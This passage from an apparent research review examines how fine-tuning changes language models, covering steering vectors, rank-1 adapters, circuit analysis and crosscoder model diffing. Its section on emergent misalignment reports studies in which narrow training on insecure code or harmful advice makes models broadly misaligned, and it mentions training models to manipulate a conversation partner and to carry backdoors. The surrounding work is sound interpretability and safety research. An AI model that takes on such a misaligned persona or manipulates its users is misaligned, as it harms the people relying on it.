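Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended these tests to two more kinds of training. One taught a model to write insecure code, and the other taught it to manipulate a conversation partner into saying a particular word, "ring" or "spring". In each case, they tested whether the model could describe the habit, although no training example described it. They used rank-1 adapters on a single layer and then replaced each adapter with a fixed vector.

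| Share of answers that describe the habit | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A fixed multiple of one direction can replace a rank-1 adapter almost as well as a multiple that varies with the input. The adapter's rank guarantees that one direction is enough, but not that the multiple can be fixed. Each vector was specific to its habit. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and swapping them gave scores of only 0.10 to 0.22.

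It is less clear that the scores measure self-awareness. Many of the questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, require a one-word answer. A vector that only makes words about risk more likely would produce the right answer without the model having any knowledge of its own habits.

### Emergent misalignment

When a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task, a constant push should also change its answers on unrelated topics, and one well-known case seems to fit this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators. They called this emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning adds something like "answer as a reckless person would" on every input, we would expect the effect to be this broad.

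Two papers from June 2025, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, made the case much easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced text datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-1 adapter could make a model broadly misaligned. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* computed a direction for each misaligned model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. It also used one model's direction to suppress misalignment in others. Models trained on different datasets had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Directions computed this way may also encode differences in the answers' content or style, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share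 a Circuit?* (2026) points out.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on the risky financial advice and again obtained broad misalignment. They could not confirm a further claim, that the adapter's vectors turn sharply just as misalignment appears. The vectors did turn suddenly around step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later rounds of training.

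The best evidence that a fixed push is sufficient comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which used the same 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions. Adding a push along these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, compared with 27.7% for a model fine-tuned on harmful data. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

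The evidence that these directions are necessary is weaker. When Nadaf removed them from the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, misalignment fell by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction from one group of layers cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Removing it from all layers cut them to 3% but made the answers less coherent. These ablations are also little evidence about whether the push is constant, because removing a direction would also remove a push along it that varied with the input.

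Later work suggests that the direction is not shared across all kinds of training data. Nadaf found that the adapters for medical, financial and sports advice shift activations in much the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But these datasets all consist of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, models trained on advice or general chat had directions similar to each other, but their similarity to the directions of models trained on code was low and sometimes negative. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the code direction did not work on their medical model.

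Drake and Eberstadt also warn that raw cosine similarity can make unrelated differences look alike, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. The directions for financial and sports advice had a raw similarity of 0.57. Rescaling the space so that activations varied equally in all directions reduced this to 0.04, and the highest similarity for any pair of datasets was then 0.27.

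Restricting the delta to low rank may encourage a general push. Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill and falls back on a general tendency the model already has. But the trend did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even under full fine-tuning. The misalignment from medical advice returned gradually as they kept more singular pieces of the delta, so no single piece was responsible.

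Even where one direction is enough to produce misalignment, it may not produce all of the misalignment. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tests whether a model's predictions of the user's turn favour harmless tasks. The rank-1 adapters for sports and financial advice removed about half of this bias, and the rank-32 adapters removed much more.

### Traces on unrelated text

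If a delta adds a constant vector to the activations, that vector should be detectable even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some played a word-hiding game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

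They ran each model and its base on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and subtracted the activations in the middle layer. They then averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions:

δ_j = average over texts of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the base model)

Averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text and leaves the constant part. To read the constant part, they used a technique called Patchscope, inserting a multiple of δ_j at the end of a prompt that repeats words in pairs so that the model would produce the word that best matched the vector. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For the cat lover, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

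They also added a multiple of δ_j at every position while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests. The steered answers generally resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-lover model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". They used the largest multiple that kept the text coherent, so the test shows what the vector encodes but exaggerates its normal effect.

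To measure how useful the traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. With the traces alone, it did so in 82%. An agent without the traces did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All documents in a narrow dataset share a topic, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that topic all the time. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to their base-model values along δ_j only. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two models and got slightly worse in the third, where resetting other directions worsened them about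 as much.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces substantially, even at one ordinary document for every ten on the false facts. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer identify the topic reliably. We would expect this from the umbrella example. If the training data also included cooking questions with normal answers, a constant push towards "umbrella" would make those answers less likely, so training would have to make the detector more selective. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the Llama model.

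Broad chat fine-tuning left little or no trace. The constant part may therefore be much larger in the narrow models that researchers build than in the models that companies release, and Minder and colleagues advise against using one as a proxy for the other. A readable average also doesn't show that the constant part causes the behaviour of interest. A model could represent baking on every input and still use a separate, conditional mechanism to state the wrong oven temperature.

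### Where a constant vector falls short

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested constant vectors on a harder kind of task, using reinforcement learning to improve four models at mathematics. They trained either all the weights, rank-4 LoRA adapters, or one constant vector at the end of each layer with the weights frozen. They trained each model separately on two sets of problems and tested it on both, which gave 16 comparisons.

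The constant vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school-level word problems from 0.6% to 73.8%, close to the 78.9% it reached after full fine-tuning. Some of this gain may reflect format, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, and a constant push is well suited to making the model do that on every problem.

In half of the comparisons, though, the vectors were more than four percentage points behind full fine-tuning. LoRA came closer in all eight of these cases, but it caught up in only one and remained between 0.7 and 3.1 points behind in the others. Sinii and colleagues therefore go further than their results when they write that LoRA closes the remaining gap. They attribute its advantage to finer control over what is added to the residual stream. This is plausible, but LoRA also had more trainable parameters than the vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate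 the benefit of responding to the input.

The backdoor result suggests that a constant vector can produce a conditional behaviour if the frozen layers already distinguish the relevant inputs and respond to the vector differently on each. A behaviour probably needs a conditional delta if it depends on something that no frozen layer computes, such as whether the prompt has an odd number of words. A constant vector will also struggle to teach several unrelated associations at once. If "City 12345" stands for Tokyo and "City 67890" for London, adding the same vector at both names would push the model towards the same city, whereas a LoRA adapter can use a separate detector for each name.

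### Telling a constant push from a gated one

A direct measure is the share of the delta's output that comes from its constant part:

constant share = |ΔWμ|² / E|ΔWh|²

The bars denote a vector's length. A constant push scores 1. A gated push that adds the same vector on a fraction p of inputs and nothing on the rest scores p, so the score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose a push is added on every prompt about the weather and on no others. If half of the prompts are about the weather, it scores 0.5 and might be mistaken for a partly constant push. If only one prompt in a hundred is about the weather, it scores 0.01.

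A researcher can't tell from the constant share whether the variable part matters for the behaviour. To find out, they can replace the vector the delta adds on each input with the average vector and see what changes. The table compares three umbrella models on equal numbers of Oslo and cooking questions. In the second model, a frozen later layer copies the third entry into the umbrella logit, but only on weather questions.

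| Mechanism | Vector added, Oslo | Vector added, cooking | Umbrella logit, Oslo / cooking | Same, with the average vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | +3 / +3 | +3 / +3 |
| Constant push, gated by a later layer | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | +3 / 0 | +3 / 0 |
| Gated push | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | +3 / +0.2 | +1.6 / +1.6 |

The last two models are hard to distinguish by their replies alone, since both mention umbrellas when asked about the weather and almost never otherwise. Averaging distinguishes them because it removes the gate only if the gate is in the delta. In a real model, the researcher would need a separate average for every changed matrix, and probably for the earliest token positions as well. Wang and colleagues excluded those positions from their comparison because the adapter's vectors sometimes became much larger there. Minder and colleagues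 took their averages from these same positions.

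## Does fine-tuning build new circuits or adjust old ones?

A constant push can produce a behaviour only if the frozen layers already respond to it in the right way. This fits the broader idea that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing parts of the base model. Researchers have tested this idea by looking for the circuit behind an ability before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that can perform a task largely on its own. The components (usually attention heads and MLP layers) are its nodes, and the connections are its edges. All components share the residual stream, so an edge represents the effect of one component's output on a later component, rather than a dedicated link between the two.

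Suppose the base model already recommends umbrellas to users who ask what to pack for a rainy trip, and fine-tuning teaches it to recommend them to users who ask about the forecast too. Fine-tuning might have adjusted the existing packing circuit so that it also responds to forecast questions, or it might have built a second route from those questions to "umbrella" that doesn't involve the packing circuit. Disabling the packing circuit should stop the new recommendations in the first case but not in the second.

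| Experiment | If fine-tuning adjusted the old circuit | If it built a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old circuit's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model | The base model starts to recommend umbrellas | Little changes |
| Ablate the old circuit in the fine-tuned model | The new habit disappears along with the packing advice | Only the packing advice disappears |
| Train the fine-tuned model to answer like the base model again | The old answers return quickly | They return slowly if the new circuit overwrote something, and quickly if it didn't |

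Further training is the weakest of these tests, because a quick return is compatible with both possibilities.

### Wrappers on synthetic tasks

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, chose tasks simple enough for them to know which abilities the base model had. In one, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most skewed setting, the letter was "a" in 99.9% of the pre-training examples, and they then fine-tuned the model to count "b". They also made "b" appear exactly one more time than "a" in some or all of the fine-tuning strings, so a model could get the right answer through a shortcut, by counting "a" as before and adding one.

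The models from the lopsided setting seem to have relied on the shortcut, since they counted "b" well only on strings where it worked. Jain and colleagues then looked for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of "a". After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier, could still recover the number of "a"s from activations in the middle of the fine-tuned model. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, removable change a wrapper.

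With further training, models from the lopsided setting relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had practised only on "b". The comparison model succeeded only at the larger learning rate. Models with more pre-training practice on "b" recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before retraining, one fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen any. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. All but one of the percentages they report are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on as few as 16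 stories, but the direction is consistent. Jain and colleagues take the result as a warning that, if safety training only adds a wrapper, a developer could remove it by accident while fine-tuning for something unrelated.

The counting results also show when wrappers are likely. The shortcut made the old ability almost sufficient for the new task, and a small learning rate made larger changes less likely. With no shortcut and a larger learning rate, the attention pattern of a compiled model changed. In the story experiment, fine-tuning was meant to remove an ability, so the results do little to explain how fine-tuning adds one.

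### The same heads in Llama-7B and its descendants

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how fine-tuning improved a model's ability to track which object is in which box. The model reads a list of what seven boxes contain, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gets 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic get 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

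To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they used path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for everything downstream, whereas path patching replaces it only where one chosen later component reads it. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on backwards. After they discarded heads that contributed little, 72 remained, in four groups:

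1. Structure readers, at the earlier mention of the box label, collect information about that part of the list.
2. Position detectors, at the label in the question, work out where in the list the right object is.
3. Position transmitters carry that position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy its name.

Patching between different lists provides evidence that the middle groups carry a position. When Prakash and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from a second list, the model tended to name the object in its own list that had the same position as the second list's answer. They couldn't determine what the structure readers do and named them after their attention pattern.

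They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. They left the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 |

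Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. Prakash and colleagues divide the last column by the one before it and report that the old circuit recovers 88% or 89% of the arithmetic models' performance. But most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. The old heads account for 7 points (44%) of Goat-7B's 16-point improvement and for 38% of FLoat-7B's. The rest of the improvement depends on other heads. When they searched for the circuit afresh in the two arithmetic models, Prakash and colleagues found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so they describe the change as an enhancement.

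### Cross-model activation patching

To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs, and theirs uses two models and one input:

1. Run Goat-7B on a question about boxes and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same question.
3. When it reaches those heads, overwrite their outputs with the saved ones.
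4. Let the rest of Llama-7B finish the computation, and record whether the answer is right.

Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially.

The value-fetcher result is less informative than it looks. These heads are the last step, so their output reflects every improvement upstream, wherever the weights changed. In the toy umbrella model, copying the changed matrix's output into the base model would raise the umbrella logit by 3 on the Oslo question even if the base model had never had an umbrella circuit. The position transmitters are better evidence for adjustment. Llama-7B's own value fetchers had to use the patched positions, and they did so successfully, so the two models must represent positions in much the same way. (The patched groups came from the larger circuits of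 the fine-tuned models, so they included some heads outside the original 72.)

### Tasks the base model does badly

Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that studies of abilities a model already has are bound to find that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits, and that developers usually fine-tune because a model does badly. They picked five kinds of mathematical problem on which Pythia-1.4B scored between 16% and 40%. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to between 79% and 100%.

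They extracted a circuit at several points during LoRA fine-tuning. For every edge, they took the difference between its activation on a normal problem and on a corrupted one, such as one with the plus sign changed to a minus. They multiplied this difference by the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between the two activations. This is the same first-order estimate as before, applied to activations instead of weights, and the averaging makes it more reliable where the gradient changes. They kept the top 5% of edges by this score as the circuit.

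From one checkpoint to the next, the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components, and they say this contradicts Prakash and colleagues.

Part of the gap between how much edges and nodes change would appear without any rewiring. Suppose a head has ten edges in the top 5%, and noise gives each an independent 30% chance of dropping out. On average the head loses three edges, but it leaves the circuit only if it loses all ten, which happens about six times in a million. Wang and colleagues measured how much a circuit's edges change when they perturb the problems without changing the model. They use this measurement to show that the circuits are stable, but it could also serve as a baseline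 for the changes during training.

Before fine-tuning, Pythia got 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 right, so if the circuit found at that stage faithfully reproduces the model's performance, it mostly produces wrong answers. It would be surprising if the circuit kept the same edges once the model could add.

Still, the edge changes seem useful. When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on those additions and subtractions reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra rank and 78.4% for an ordinary adapter with more parameters. This is good evidence that the method finds layers where extra capacity helps, but such layers could exist whether fine-tuning builds new circuits or adjusts old ones.

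Their results on combined problems suggest reuse. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the merged circuit with the one for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. These shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges, while the two single-step circuits shared 51.

Prakash and colleagues found more than twice as many heads in the circuit after fine-tuning, but they called the change enhancement because the added heads performed functions the circuit already had. Wang and colleagues called the fine-tuned circuit new because its connections differed, although its nodes were mostly the same. Both papers use parts of the base architecture as nodes, whereas *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) builds circuits out of an adapter's own units.

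### New directions in activation space

Fine-tuning could also leave the components in place and change the directions they use. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) tested this for LoRA on word-sense disambiguation (deciding, for instance, whether "bank" refers to money or a river). They report that LoRA learned new directions for telling senses apart rather than reshaping old ones, and that the new directions were in the middle layers, at the token positions that matter for the task. In their view, this explains why the adapted models did well on text like the training data and poorly on text from other domains.

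Poor transfer doesn't show whether fine-tuning built a new circuit, because a wrapper can transfer badly too. For example, the model that counted "a" and added one failed on strings where that shortcut didn't hold. And a direction that separates two senses for the first time after fine-tuning may have had another use in the base model.

Prasanth K makes a stronger claim for novelty, based on rank-4 to rank-32 adapters for Gemma-2-9B. He subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. He then compared its 16,384 directions with as many from an existing autoencoder for the base model. On average, an adapter direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with its closest match among the base model's directions. The principal angles between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two sets averaged 73.7 degrees,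 where 0 degrees means a shared direction and 90 degrees means perpendicular ones.

These figures need a comparison with chance. Prasanth K reports the best of 16,384 matches, and for random directions in a space of 3584 dimensions the best match would typically have a similarity of about 0.07. The expected similarity he gives, about zero, is right only for a single pair. Two random subspaces of the same size would have an average principal angle of about 77 degrees. The adapter directions are therefore about as closely related to the base model's as random directions would be, or slightly more. This may be because many of the 16,384 directions were rarely active and stayed close to their random starting values. Weighting each direction by its use would test this.

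Prasanth K also passed the differences through the base model's autoencoder, which reconstructed them with errors larger than the differences. An autoencoder trained on the differences had relative errors between 0.34 and 0.65. This shows that the differences have structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is new to the base model, because the base autoencoder was trained on whole activations and its offsets and thresholds don't suit differences. A fairer test would encode the two models' activations separately and subtract the results.

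The difference at a given layer also includes the effects of all earlier layers, not only the adapter's contribution at that layer. The difference's average length grew from about 18 at layer 5 to more than 320 at layer 38. Much of that growth presumably comes from frozen components acting on changed inputs, and their outputs should lie along the base model's usual directions. This is another reason to doubt the comparison before concluding that the features are new.

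### Early layers or late ones

The studies also disagree about where fine-tuning has its effect. Zuo and colleagues, whose adapters worked largely through frozen MLP blocks, found the largest contributions in the early layers of a small Qwen model. They listed the seven most important of its 24 layers for each of four training sets, and the first three layers were on every list. Any two lists shared about four layers on average, compared with two expected by chance, so most of the overlap comes from those first three. The other important layers included 10, 12 and 14 for code, and 17 and 23 for Chinese instructions.

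These scores come from replacing a whole block's output, although the paper's title mentions path patching. They show which blocks an adapter's effect passes through, but not which connections the adapter changed. The scores are also biased toward early blocks, because replacing one changes the input to every later layer.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, report the opposite trend for Llama2-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on mathematics, code and common-sense questions. They added noise to some of the input, restored the clean activation at one layer, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In the base model, restoring lower layers helped most. After fine-tuning, the effect shifted towards higher layers. When they fine-tuned one layer at a time on mathematics, the higher layers gave larger gains with less damage to general knowledge.

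Zhang and colleagues describe this as knowledge moving upwards. But their scores are shares of a total, so a higher layer's share can grow simply because restoring the lower layers has become less effective. The two papers also differ in model size, task and intervention. Neither finding seems to be evidence for building new circuits over adjusting old ones, since fine-tuning could do either at any depth.

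### Dictionaries trained on both models at once

Prasanth K had to match two separately trained dictionaries, and such matching is unreliable even between dictionaries for the same model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training one dictionary on both models. They describe the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, a forum post, gives a simple explanation of the procedure, which is to run the same text through both models, join the two activation vectors into one of twice the length, and train a sparse autoencoder on the result.

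Each feature j then has one activation f_j(x), which applies to both models, and a separate vector for each model:

base activation ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^chat + constant

A feature for "rain" should have vectors of similar length in both models, while a feature that exists only after fine-tuning should have a vector of length zero in the base model. The lengths therefore seem to identify new features directly. Lindsey and colleagues found features of this kind and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them.

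*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many such features are artefacts of the L1 penalty. This penalty keeps the dictionary sparse by penalising each feature by its activation times the summed lengths of its two vectors. It can make an old feature look new in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes a short base vector to zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. If the penalty adds 1 per unit of length to the squared error, the total is lowest when the learned vectors have length 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at half strength.

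In latent decoupling, the dictionary splits one concept into two features. A shared feature whose vector has length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

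To detect both problems, they asked how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They multiplied the feature's contribution by whatever number β gave the best fit to each model, and took the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Computing the ratio for the part of the base activation that the dictionary reconstructs reveals decoupling, and computing it for the part the dictionary misses reveals shrinkage. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test.

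To remedy this, they drop the penalty on length and keep only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, a method called BatchTopK. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the limited places. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One was active when a user had stated something false, another when a user asked the model about its own feelings, and several on different kinds of requests the model refuses.

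Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations at the middle layer and ran the rest of the chat model from there. This closed 78% of the gap in KL divergence from the real chat model over the first few tokens of a reply, and 59% over whole replies. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features they tested closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the lengths did not predict which features were important. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct was at least as important as the part it captured.

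About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the tokens that mark whose turn it is. Pretraining does little to give these markers meaning, so it is plausible that these features are new. But in a crosscoder, both models share each feature's activation, so an old feature that becomes active on different inputs after fine-tuning can look like a new one. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell the two cases apart.

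Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related difficulty in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many unrelated inputs, which made them hard to interpret. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead start from a dictionary for the base model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each feature keeps its identity, so they can see which ones change.

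### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "new". The toy umbrella delta reads activation entries that the base model already uses for weather and writes to the entry that already determines the umbrella logit. Whether this counts as a new circuit depends on what a researcher compares.

| Comparison | Verdict on the toy umbrella delta |
|---|---|
| Components | New, if the changed matrix had no part in the base model's umbrella answers |
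| Connections | New, because weather information now reaches the umbrella logit by another route |
| Directions | Old, because the base model already uses them all |
| Whether the base model's behaviour can return | Old, but removing any delta restores the base model |

The choice of task also matters. When the base model already scores 66% on a task, fine-tuning can improve an existing ability, but when it scores 18%, as on addition, fine-tuning may have to assemble more. Still, none of these studies shows a fine-tuned language model using a circuit that works independently of the base model's circuits. The safest reading is that fine-tuning usually makes new connections between existing parts, and makes more of them when the base model is worse at the task.

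A sharper experiment would identify the circuit in the base model, then split the delta into the part inside that circuit and the part outside it. In Goat-7B, for example, a researcher could keep the delta only in the original 72 heads and restore the base weights everywhere else. This would preserve what the other heads did in the base model, which Prakash and colleagues removed by replacing those heads with averages. If most of the 16-point improvement remained, fine-tuning would have adjusted the old circuit. The evidence for a new circuit would be strong if the improvement disappeared in this test but remained when the researcher kept only the delta outside the 72 heads, even after ablating the old heads. Random sets of 72 heads would provide a baseline. A mixed result is quite possible, and would at least quantify how much each part of the delta contributes.

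A direction that seems new after fine-tuning may be one that the base model's later layers can already use. To test this, a researcher could add the direction to the base model's activations and see whether the behaviour appears. If it does, as it did with the fixed vectors in the previous section, fine-tuning has created a new way to trigger mechanisms the base model already had. If the direction has an effect only when the later layers are fine-tuned too, the model has learned both to produce a signal and to respond to it, which would be harder to describe as an adjustment than any other result discussed here.

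## Can fine-tuning be restricted so that its change is readable, and do the findings carry over?

The studies in the previous section searched for circuits in models that had already been fine-tuned. A researcher who controls the training can instead choose the form of the delta in advance, so that it has few parts and each produces a single number per token. A rank-1 adapter is the simplest example, with one detector and one writer in each matrix. Recording the detector's reading at every token therefore captures everything the adapter did in that matrix.

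This is useful only if such a small delta can change the model in a way worth explaining. We can also learn little about other models from the findings unless ordinary fine-tuning makes the same kind of change.

### Rank-1 adapters for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried the approach on a demanding skill. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They trained one version with full fine-tuning and another with a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven matrices in every layer. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

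| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares in the last column are rough because AIME has only 30 problems, of which the rank-1 model solved 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18. Still, a single pair of directions per matrix was clearly enough to produce most of the improvement.

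With 64 layers, the adapter gives 448 readings at each token, 192 from MLP matrices and 256 from attention matrices. To find out what each detector responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages with its strongest readings. They asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe the pattern in at most ten words and grade it as specific, broad but consistent, or a mixture of unrelated things. About 22% of the detectors were graded specific, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons in the base model. The detectors responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider a step, and another to single-letter variables and exponents.

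They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 readings together. Of its roughly 2,000 usable features, 62% got the top grade, so a recognisable unit is often a combination of detectors across layers. This loses some of the simplicity that motivated the rank-1 adapter, because there are now about 2,000 features to follow instead of 448 readings.

The grades are weak evidence about function because the same language model wrote and graded each description, and it saw only the passages with the strongest readings. A detector could get the top grade for "Wait" and still have moderate readings on unrelated text, and a rank-1 piece has no threshold to suppress them. Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions often miss a feature's true role. They used the directions as steering vectors to try to confirm that they affect the output, but the results were inconclusive. The vectors usually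 had to be more than 50 times their normal size to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly.

Ablations showed the location of the change more clearly. Ward and colleagues switched off parts of the adapter and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact version. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, and the pieces on the MLP's gate matrices had the largest average effect. Without the attention pieces, the model scored lower on the benchmarks but still beat the base model. Without the MLP pieces, it did much worse, and on one benchmark it fell below the base model. The attention pieces can therefore do harm on their own, so the two groups interact and these ablations can't divide the gain between them. The result still fits Thinking Machines' finding that attention-only adapters learn less well than MLP-only ones.

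### A wide adapter with few active units

A rank-1 adapter has to put everything it learns in a matrix into one direction pair. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, by Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, argues that such a pair is bound to mix several meanings. Their alternative, TopKLoRA, has many pairs but uses only a few at each token. For an input x, it adds

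(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiments with Gemma-2-2B, each adapted matrix has 64 units, of which at most eight are active at any token. Which units are active depends on the input, so the update is not a fixed matrix, and a developer can't merge it into the base weights as with ordinary LoRA.

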